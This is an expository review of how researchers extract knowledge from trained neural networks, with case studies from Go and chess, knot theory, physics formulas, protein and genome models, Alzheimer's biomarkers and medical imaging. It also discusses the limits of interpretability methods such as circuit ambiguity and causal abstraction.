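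Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the effect on more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had the Go program KataGo estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's own choice. The closer the two estimates, the better the decision. After adjusting for differences between players, they found that decision quality changed little over the first 66 years and rose substantially after 2016.

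Players also departed from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues recorded the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves historically new. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, both kinds of move improved and the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

The obvious suspicion is that the professionals had memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found several reasons to think that this was only part of the explanation:

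- Quality also rose among the 60 percent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice.
- It rose for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before.
- It rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

These results suggest that players learned something more general than a list of moves, but they don't show what. A player could come to favor the kinds of moves a program plays without being able to explain why. KataGo is one of the programs players typically learn from, and the measure also relies on it to rate their moves, so the ratings may be biased toward its style. This seems a minor problem, since KataGo is far stronger than any person.

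The timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but other evidence suggests they did. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play was stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. The review also reports a natural experiment in which Korean players who had no access to such a program during army service did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

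The Go results and the chess study are hard to compare because the Go professionals had years to practise, while the chess grandmasters had a short course. But the Go results set a demanding baseline, because people can learn some of a superhuman program's knowledge from its outputs if they can query it as often as they like. Chess players have had strong programs for decades, so a concept taken from AlphaZero's network is most valuable if it teaches them something that ordinary work with an engine would not, or teaches it faster. Games are also an unusually favorable case. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls them a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

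### Planning inside Leela Chess Zero

Activations can reveal how a network chooses its moves, which a list of the moves does not. Leela Chess Zero is an openly available program that follows AlphaZero's design, but the version researchers have studied most uses a transformer with 109 million parameters, which treats each of the 64 squares like a token. Even without search, this network has a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. It might play that well by recognising patterns or by working out future moves internally.

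*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tested whether a chess network looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. The network receives only the puzzle's starting position. If it looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of the knight move.

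To measure this, the researchers altered each position slightly so that the best move changed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original one. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where move 3 ends, the odds of the correct first move fell by a factor of about 6.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends, even the most influential other square had a much smaller effect.

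They also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of move 3 back to the square of move 1 through one of roughly 1.5 million attention values. Setting that value to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than 4.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square where move 3 ends with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

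The probe result and the interventions agree, which is strong evidence of look-ahead. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network does it in every position. They also examined only one line of play per puzzle.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to moves 5 and 7, counting both players' moves. Accuracy declined for later moves, and move 7 seemed to be near the limit. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one often led the network to choose the other, so it evidently evaluates more than one line. The mechanism also varied with the type of puzzle. The attention value identified by Jenner and colleagues was most important in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

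The network can also compute the right move in an earlier layer and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final layer did not. Most of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of them the network chose a quiet move instead. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally. When the researchers changed the activations in the second-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

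This is unstated knowledge in a chess program, and examining its internals revealed both the missing answer and a likely reason for the mistake. The knowledge would be harder to use without an answer key, because the last layer improves the network's play overall. In a tournament between the layers, it raised the rating from 1,670 to 2,268, so a player who always trusted the earlier layer would do much worse. The correction also used a concept, threats, that Sandmann and colleagues took from the older chess program Stockfish. When Leela searches, as it normally does, it usually outputs the discarded solution anyway.

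## Scientific findings recovered from trained networks

A chess program can check an idea by calculating whether it works, but a scientific idea has to be checked by proof, measurement or experiment. Proof is the most conclusive, and researchers have found and proved two results in pure mathematics with the help of trained networks.

### A link between two descriptions of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, while others, including a whole number called the *signature*, come from algebra. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

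To look for one, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On new knots it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 percent, and it was never off by more than 2. To find out which invariants mattered, they computed for each input xᵢ

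rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's loss on one knot and the derivative measures how strongly the loss responds to a slight change in xᵢ. Methods that trace a network's output back to its inputs in this way are called *attribution*.

Three numbers stood out, and a new network that received only those three did equally well. All three describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot, which becomes a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side of the parallelogram has length λ. The other is a complex number μ, whose real and imaginary parts are the remaining two inputs. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

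slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²,

where Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope, and a linear model that used only the slope was right 78 percent of the time, just like the original network.

In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the stevedore knot has λ = 3.93 and μ = 0.72 + 1.02i, so its slope is 1.83 and half the slope is 0.91. Its signature is 0. For a more complicated knot, half the slope is −9.3 and the signature is −8. Since a knot's signature is always even, one could try rounding half the slope to the nearest even number. This gives the correct signature for the stevedore knot but is off by 2 for the other.

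The team first conjectured that the difference between twice the signature (σ) and the slope could never exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's volume (another invariant) plus a constant. Several large data sets agreed with this, but the mathematicians then constructed special knots that violated it. They added another invariant, the injectivity radius, which is small where the space around the knot is narrow, and proved that

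|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c and every knot with this kind of geometry. The false conjecture shows the limits of what they could learn from the network, whose accuracy reflected only the kinds of knots in its data.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argues that the network played a small part in this. He says machine learning contributed to only two of eleven steps and showed only that three of the dozen inputs predicted most of the signature. The mathematicians chose the inputs, devised the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, given so few inputs and millions of examples. His argument that deep learning was unnecessary here is convincing, but the theorem is still new.

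The same project produced a second theorem, and Davis agrees that the network contributed much more to this one. The theorem concerns a 40-year-old conjecture in representation theory, the study of symmetry. The conjecture says that a certain graph contains all the information needed to compute a certain polynomial. The graphs can have more than 360,000 nodes, so mathematicians can't develop an intuition for them by looking. A network trained on about 24,000 graphs predicted the polynomial's coefficients with accuracies from 63 to 98 percent. When the network received only a part of each graph, one suggested by earlier research, accuracy rose to between 95 and 99 percent.

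Davies and colleagues then used attribution to find the parts of the graphs that the predictions depended on. One type of edge was unexpectedly common there, even though the network had received no information about edge types. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two pieces, and they proved that a particular split of this kind yields the polynomial. They also conjectured that any such split yields it, and confirmed this by computer for about three million graphs. If true, the new conjecture would settle the original one. Davis, however, sees the work as a continuation of decades of computer experiments in mathematics, since it took expert knowledge to design the network, choose the experiments and interpret them.

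### Networks built to yield equations

In physics, the desired result is often a formula. Symbolic regression, the automatic search for a formula, returned nonsense when Vafa and colleagues applied it to their orbit network. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used *graph networks* to show that symbolic regression works much better on networks whose parts correspond to the parts of a physical theory.

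A graph network for moving particles computes a *message*, a list of numbers, for every pair of particles, then adds up the messages that reach each particle to predict its acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same form, with forces in place of messages, but the network's messages need not correspond to forces. Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles with known forces in two dimensions and checked how well the true forces accounted for the most variable numbers in the messages. For an inverse-square attraction, the R² was 0.004 when each message could contain 100 numbers. It was 0.993 when they allowed only two numbers, and 0.990 when they allowed 100 but penalised large values. For charged particles, the two-number limit raised the R² to 0.947, but the penalty didn't help (0.004).

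Once the messages behave like forces, symbolic regression is much easier because it can fit each part of the network separately. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, compared with two billion formulas when searching for one after the other. Cranmer and colleagues recovered many, but not all, of the simulated force laws this way.

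They also tried the method on a problem with no known answer. In a simulation of the universe, dark matter had gathered into about 216,000 clumps, called halos, and the network had to predict the excess density of matter at each one (δ) from its neighbors. The formula they extracted was

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇),

where M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ the mass of a neighbor, rⱼ the distance to it and the C's are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula designed by hand. The new formula has seven constants and the other only three, so part of the improvement could come from its flexibility.

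A further test reduces this worry. Cranmer and colleagues withheld the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the whole procedure and obtained a formula of the same form. The network was more accurate than the formula on the halos it had trained on (an error of 0.063 compared with 0.081) but less accurate on the withheld ones (0.142 compared with 0.089). So a short equation taken from a network can apply more widely than the network. But all the halos came from one simulated universe, and the test used no astronomical observations.

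Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulations to the real solar system. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They did not give the network the bodies' masses, but assigned each body one adjustable number that the network learned along with its weights. They then used symbolic regression to test over a hundred million formulas, and the one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation.

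The learned masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent, and forecasts for the next three years were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon whose motion would reveal its mass.

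Vafa and colleagues' network failed at a similar task, but Lemos and colleagues had given theirs much of the theory in advance. It could represent only forces between pairs of bodies that add up, are equal and opposite, and produce an acceleration inversely proportional to a fixed property of the body. It used only relative positions, and the researchers rotated the data at random so that no direction was special. They gave it distances on a logarithmic scale. Only the force's dependence on mass and distance remained to be found. Lemos and colleagues say the recovery was possible only with such assumptions and present it as a test of the method.

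Posner and colleagues generalize from the failures, writing that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They conclude that developers have to encourage an explanatory structure during training and can't count on extracting one afterwards. The graph networks support this view, but they also show that encouraging a structure requires knowing what form the explanation will take before finding it.

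### New results from real measurements

The same approach has produced formulas and measurements that were not in any textbook. Rogue waves are ocean waves more than twice as high as the *significant wave height*, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023), in *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, used records of 1.4 billion waves from 158 buoys off US coasts to train networks that predict the probability of a rogue wave. They used only inputs that could plausibly cause such waves. They chose one of the 24 networks because it predicted well and changed little when retrained on particular conditions, such as winter or shallow water. Coincidental patterns tend to differ between such conditions, so this stability is some evidence that the network relies on causes.

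Symbolic regression turned the network into

p = exp(−12 + 3.8r − ½ ln s + 66ε² − √ε − 0.23ε / (dw)),

where p is the probability that a wave is a rogue wave, r measures how closely the heights of crests match the depths of the troughs next to them, s is the spread of wave directions in radians, ε the steepness, d the depth of the water relative to the wavelength and w the range of wave frequencies. For r = 0.88, s = 0.23, ε = 0.008, d = 0.6 and w = 0.14, the exponent is about −8, so roughly one wave in 3,000 is a rogue wave. This is near the top of the range. In other seas, the probability falls to one in 100,000.

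The first two terms, −12 + 3.8r, nearly match an existing theory, which gives about −12 + 4r. The term for wave directions has no counterpart in any quantitative theory. Häfner and colleagues suspect that −√ε reflects either wave breaking or a sensor fault. On buoys not used in training, the one-line formula beat existing theories in every condition except one type of shallow-water wave, and it did almost as well as the network.

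This confirms the formula as a way of predicting rogue waves. It is much weaker evidence for the physical meaning of each term, because all the buoys make the same type of measurement and the researchers chose the final equation by hand. They required it to contain every input and to use steepness at least twice.

Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied dusty plasma, an ionised gas with tiny charged particles floating in it, in the laboratory. They filmed 9 to 18 particles at a time and trained three small networks together, one for the forces between particles, one for outside forces and one for drag. The combined model explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the particles' accelerations. The forces between two particles were often unequal, because ions stream past each particle and leave a wake below it that affects others.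 Lemos and colleagues made their law easier to find by assuming equal and opposite forces, but a model with that assumption could not have represented the unequal forces in the plasma.

The standard theory predicts that a particle's charge grows with the cube root of its mass, a power of 1/3. In the experiments, the power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. For a particle with eight times the mass of another, a power of 1/3 gives twice the charge and a power of 0.80 gives more than five times. Yu and colleagues also found that the force reaches farther between larger particles, although researchers usually assume that its range depends only on the plasma. Researchers had already reported such an effect from an earlier experiment.

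Two checks support these measurements. Yu and colleagues used separate networks to estimate each particle's mass from the drag and from the forces, and the two estimates agreed. When they ran the method on simulated particles that obeyed the cube-root rule, it recovered the masses and charges well. But they can't explain the result. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are the obvious candidate, but those should push the power below 1/3. For now the result is a well-supported anomaly that another laboratory could check with a different method.

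Weather models are much larger, and the evidence from them so far concerns known physics. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather artificial situations, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics. Pangu-Weather was trained only on records of past weather, yet its responses agreed with what meteorologists expect from theory. Hakim and Masanam used the model as a simulated atmosphere for experiments and did not examine its activations.

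### Proteins, genomes and antibiotics

In biology, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which require no assumption about the form of the answer. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou applied SAEs to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds other molecules. Single neurons matched far fewer concepts. When they scrambled the model's weights as a control, the SAEs still found features for individual amino acids but none for more complex concepts, so the model must have learned the complex ones in training.

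One SAE feature responded to a pattern called the Nudix box in a protein for which the study's database did not list it. A second database did list it. An SAE can therefore fill gaps in existing records, which is useful, but the pattern in this case was already known.

The results for the genome model Evo 2 are similar. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Garyk Brixi and colleagues (2025) report features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes and for elements of protein structure. Another feature was active on dormant viruses in the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their CRISPR defence. Biologists already knew about all of these concepts. Neither study used laboratory experiments to confirm a new concept taken from a feature.

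This pattern arises partly because researchers identify features by comparing them with databases of known annotations. Any new biology would be among the thousands of features that match no annotation, but so would features that combine several familiar things or reflect quirks of the data. Telling these apart would take experiments.

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Felix Wong and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method to search for antibiotics and tested its predictions in the laboratory. They first tested about 39,000 compounds on bacteria and on human cells, and trained graph networks to predict the results. They then ran the networks on 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, a search program removed parts of the molecule and reran the network to find a small fragment that still scored highly. The team bought and tested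 283 compounds, and those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* came disproportionately from the groups that shared such a fragment. One group of compounds also reduced resistant infections in mice.

The fragments helped chemists see what the promising compounds had in common, and experiments confirmed that one group of these compounds works. The search used only the network's inputs and outputs. It identified only which part of the molecule matters and did not explain how the compounds kill bacteria.

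### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in blood

SAEs have produced at least one medical hypothesis that researchers did not expect. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on DNA sequences that included *methylation*, chemical tags that affect which genes are active. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of them patients. The trade publication GEN reported a success rate of 89 percent for detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97 percent when combined with protein markers.

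In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire used probes to show that the model's last layer contained information about both methylation and fragment length. The probes couldn't show which of these the diagnosis depended on, so Goodfire trained an SAE on that layer and used attribution to find the features that most influenced the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of its decisions, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on methylation, although cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumors.

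A connection is biologically plausible. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools and usually breaks between them, which yields many fragments of about 167 base pairs. If the disease changes how DNA is packed or how cells die, the fragment lengths could change too.

To test the idea without Pleiades, Goodfire computed seven statistics of fragment length for each of 354 regions of DNA, or 2,478 candidates altogether. Repeated resampling of the 81 people left 11 of them, which went into a simple classifier. Goodfire tested it on 25 people from another study and repeated the procedure for two types of marker that others had proposed:

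| Information used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, but only slightly better if the true value is near the bottom of the interval. The first three intervals overlap too much for data from 25 people to establish that length is a better marker than methylation.

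Testing on a separate group guards against the possibility that 11 of 2,478 candidates fitted the first group by chance. It protects less against differences in how samples were handled. For example, if blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells break open and add long pieces of DNA. Goodfire acknowledges that length might track a confounder like this instead of the disease. The classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's patients (0.51), which could mean that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's or that the classifier doesn't work on samples from a third source.

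On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. "Finding" seems premature. Goodfire's description of the method as "hypothesis triage" is more accurate, since the model was used to choose which of many possible signals to test first. Someone without access to the activations could have shortened the fragments in the input and checked whether the diagnosis changed, but only if they had already thought of fragment length.

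### Sex in photographs of the eye

In the Alzheimer's case, the explanation turned out to be a quantity that any laboratory can measure. Networks trained on medical images have been harder to explain. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 284,000 patients. The networks could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had never been able to do this and knew of no visible difference. This is a rare case where a network demonstrably learned something new to people and its predictions could be checked against recorded answers.

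Maps of the areas that influenced the network highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but didn't show which features of those areas mattered. To narrow this down, Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used a network that scores small patches of the image separately and averages the results. It did about as well as an ordinary network, so the overall arrangement of the eye can't be essential. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted as evidence for a man, and patches from the macula, the area of sharpest vision, as evidence for a woman.

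Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) went furthest, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network on the same task, studied images showing what influenced its predictions, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about differences between male and female eyes. Nine of these held up in a second set of photographs, and five of the nine in a third. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing and did significantly better afterwards.

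The design is a good example for other fields because the network was used only to generate hypotheses, which were then tested on fresh data. Nine of the original 14 hypotheses failed at one stage or the other, so accepting a plausible reading of the maps without those tests would have been a mistake more often than not.

But the five differences are averages over many eyes, and nobody has shown that they account for most of the network's accuracy. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues (2020) measured features of the retina that people can see, such as its color and the angles of its vessels, and a formula based on these reached an AUC of about 0.78. If 0.5 is the baseline, that is roughly 60 percent of the way to Poplin and colleagues' 0.97, although the two studies used very different groups of people. More measurements might raise the figure, or the rest of the network's accuracy might come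 from many faint cues that no doctor could use.

### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists can't do this, and X-rays don't show skin color. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body mass index, breast density and disease each predicted race only slightly better than chance. The networks still worked on cropped, blurred and noisy images, including some barely recognizable as X-rays, and no single part of the body accounted for the result.

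Some of the signal appears to come from how technicians take and process the images. William Lotter (2024) found that the contrast settings and the size of the area in view influenced a network's predictions of race. Correcting for such factors also reduced a diagnostic bias in which networks missed disease more often in some groups than in others. To that extent, they resemble the image models that identified fish by the anglers' fingers. The networks learned something true about the data, but it concerned hospitals and equipment more than bodies. It isn't known how much of the signal this explains, or whether the rest has anything to do with anatomy.

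Researchers could not tell from accuracy which of the two image cases would lead to anatomical findings, since performance was equally surprising in both. The eye images gave them a better starting point because the maps highlighted structures that doctors can name and measure. In the X-rays, the signal was spread throughout the image, so there was no obvious structure to measure.

### Counting the results

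The table sorts these cases by what came out. A *rediscovery* is something people already knew. A *new hypothesis* still lacks a decisive test outside the data or the model that suggested it. A *confirmed* result has passed one:

| Case | Result | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knots | Link between signature and slope | Proof | Confirmed |
| Symmetry | Way to compute a polynomial from a graph | Proof | Confirmed |
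| Simulated particles | Force laws | Known answer | Rediscovery |
| Solar system | Newton's law of gravitation | Known answer | Rediscovery |
| Dark matter | Formula for density | Same simulation | New hypothesis |
| Rogue waves | Formula for probability | New buoys | Confirmed as a predictor |
| Dusty plasma | Unexpected charges | Two mass estimates, simulation | New hypothesis |
| Weather | Expected responses | Known theory | Rediscovery |
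| Proteins | Binding sites, motifs | Databases | Rediscovery |
| Genomes | Gene boundaries, viruses | Databases | Rediscovery |
| Antibiotics | Group of active compounds | Laboratory, mice | Confirmed |
| Alzheimer's disease | Fragment length as a marker | 25 people | New hypothesis |
| Retina | Five differences between the sexes | New photographs | Confirmed, partial explanation |
| X-rays | Effect of imaging settings | Changed settings | Mostly unexplained |

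In total, there are five rediscoveries, three new hypotheses, five confirmed results and one signal that remains mostly unexplained. These counts don't give a success rate, because researchers seldom publish attempts that recovered nothing. Some classifications are debatable. For example, a stricter reader might count the rogue wave formula as a hypothesis until someone tests it with other instruments.

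In all five confirmed results, researchers studied how a network's output depends on inputs that experts could already name or point to, such as the steepness of a wave or a part of a molecule. None came from breaking activations down into features, as SAEs do. SAEs did produce two of the rediscoveries and the Alzheimer's hypothesis, which was also about a measurable property of the input. So far, the new and confirmed findings have mostly shown researchers which familiar quantities to combine or examine more closely.

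## Whether what is recovered is knowledge for people

A flagpole's height follows from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun:

height = shadow × tan(angle).

Posner and colleagues use the flagpole, an old example from the philosophy of science, to show how far an accurate prediction can be from an explanation. A network trained on enough measurements could learn to predict a flagpole's height from its shadow, and symbolic regression could probably recover a formula for the height from the network. The formula would be correct and useful, but it would not explain the height, because the pole's height determines the length of the shadow. Lengthening the shadow by holding up a board would not make the pole taller.

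### A mechanism in the model as a hypothesis about the world

Posner and colleagues hold that a good explanation uses as few reusable mechanisms as possible to account for as many observations as possible. Ordinary training doesn't reward this kind of organization, so they want to build it in. Their design, called *Mechanistic World Models*, would learn a set of variables, a library of rules for how variables change, and a way of combining the rules for each particular system. Training would favor small libraries whose rules work in many systems. One rule for friction might then cover both a sliding block and a swinging pendulum.

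This design is attractive mainly because a general preference for few, reusable rules requires less advance knowledge than the graph networks that recovered Newton's law needed. But the design is still only a proposal, and Posner and colleagues concede that larger predictive models might develop the same abilities without it. Their claim that training has to encourage structure fits the orbit network, which predicted the motion of planets without learning gravity, better than it fits AlphaZero, which came to represent king safety without being designed to.

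A model's mechanism can suggest what to look for in the world, even if the world works differently. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat any mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about what is being modeled. They say researchers should then test these hypotheses with new data, measurements or experiments, if possible without using the model. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes the same case for neuroscience, arguing that a model's mechanisms can suggest experiments on brains even though they may well differ from the brain's.

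In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues that scientists can legitimately use an opaque network in this way. He relies on an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the *context of justification*, in which they establish that it is true. In the work on knots, mathematicians looked for a connection because the network was accurate, and they used its most influential inputs to decide where to look. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem would still hold even if someone found a serious bug in the code. Duede thinks a network's opacity becomes a problem mainly when its output is itself the scientific claim, as with a predicted protein structure that nobody has measured.

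*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) replies that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists judge which outputs deserve attention partly by a method's track record. To see how much a track record can matter, suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses drawn from a model's features, and its test confirms 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. If one hypothesis in five is true, the laboratory confirms 160 true ones and 40 false ones. If only one in a hundred is true, it confirms 8 true ones and about 50 false ones, so most of the hypotheses it confirms are false.

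Unlike proofs, most experiments have this weakness, so it is worth recording how often a method's hypotheses hold up. The retina study is one of the few that reported this. Five of its 14 hypotheses held up in two rounds of tests on new photographs.

### Several explanations of one network

A hypothesis taken from a model also depends on which explanation of the model researchers happened to find. Consider a network that has to output 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. (Logicians call this function XOR.) The network has four neurons and computes

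output = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄),

where anything above ¼ counts as a 1:

| A | B | h₁ = max(0, A − B) | h₂ = max(0, B − A) | h₃ = A + B | h₄ = max(0, A + B − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two different explanations of a network can each reproduce its behavior while leaving out half of the network. A researcher who deletes h₃ and h₄ finds that the remaining neurons still answer all four cases correctly, with an output of ½ in place of 1. The obvious explanation is that the network checks for "A without B" and for "B without A". A colleague who deletes h₁ and h₂ instead also gets four correct answers, and concludes that the network checks for "at least one" and then rules out "both".

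Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons on the same function and tested every part that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 parts that computed the function perfectly on their own. They could also read the neurons in each part as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Part of the ambiguity comes from the choice of cutoff between "off" and "on". A neuron like h₃, with values of 0, 1 and 2, can stand for "at least one" or for "both", depending on the cutoff.

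They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be running. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. As they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one.

These networks are tiny, and large models may differ. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several functions (up to four) at once, and a language model has to learn a great many. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" they should output D. An automatic method removed connections that seemed to make little difference,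 leaving a *circuit* that could still do the task. The researchers ran this method 75 times, with words of different frequency.

The circuits for copying rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99 percent of their performance. Even repeated runs with words of similar frequency produced different circuits. So the method seems to find one of many equivalent descriptions of a single computation, which is a milder problem than finding two incompatible algorithms. Still, a difference between two circuit diagrams is poor evidence that the mechanisms differ.

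More interventions can often tell rival explanations apart. In the four-neuron network, the first researcher's account predicts that switching off h₁ will cause an error when A is 1 and B is 0. No error occurs, because the other half of the network still outputs ½. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues recommend this kind of targeted test when several mechanisms are each sufficient. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state their assumptions, for example that the parts they changed account for all the causal pathways.

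An intervention can also mislead. Hu and colleagues mention an experiment on zebra finches in which switching off one brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing, while birds that had permanently lost the region soon recovered their song. The sudden change had disturbed other regions, so its immediate effect did not show what the silenced region contributed. To establish what a component does, researchers have to predict which other quantities will change and which will stay the same.

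### When the test does the work

One of the strictest ways to compare a network with an algorithm is *causal abstraction*. Take the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would note whether the person giving was named first or second, and then output the other name. Researchers test whether a model works this way in four steps:

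1. Find a map φ that rewrites the activations of one layer as a new list of numbers, part of which is supposed to record who was named first.
2. Replace that part with the corresponding part from a sentence with the opposite order.
3. Reverse the map and let the model continue from the altered activations.
4. Check whether the model now outputs the name that the algorithm would output after the same change.

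Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect φ exists for practically any algorithm that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network also solves the task and that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated φ can then do the algorithm's computation itself, leaving the network only to supply the output: it identifies both sentences from their activations, computes the algorithm's answer, and produces activations that make the network give that answer.

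In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach 100 percent agreement even on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With linear maps, agreement came close to perfect only once a model was fully trained. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough, so the simplicity of the map that works may be better evidence than the agreement itself.

This is the old dispute about how powerful a probe should be allowed to be, and it applies to causal tests too. Restricting φ to linear maps prevents the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Linear maps could miss a concept new to people if the network stored it nonlinearly, and a map flexible enough to find it could also find it in a network that had learned nothing.

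Some researchers accept several valid explanations of a network if each one helps people predict and control what the network will do. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. In science, whether having several explanations is a problem depends on what they are used for. Both accounts of the four-neuron network describe the same relation between A, B and the output, so a researcher who only wants to know that relation can use either. The ambiguity is a problem when a researcher assumes that the network's intermediate steps correspond to steps in nature, such as one gene switching on another.

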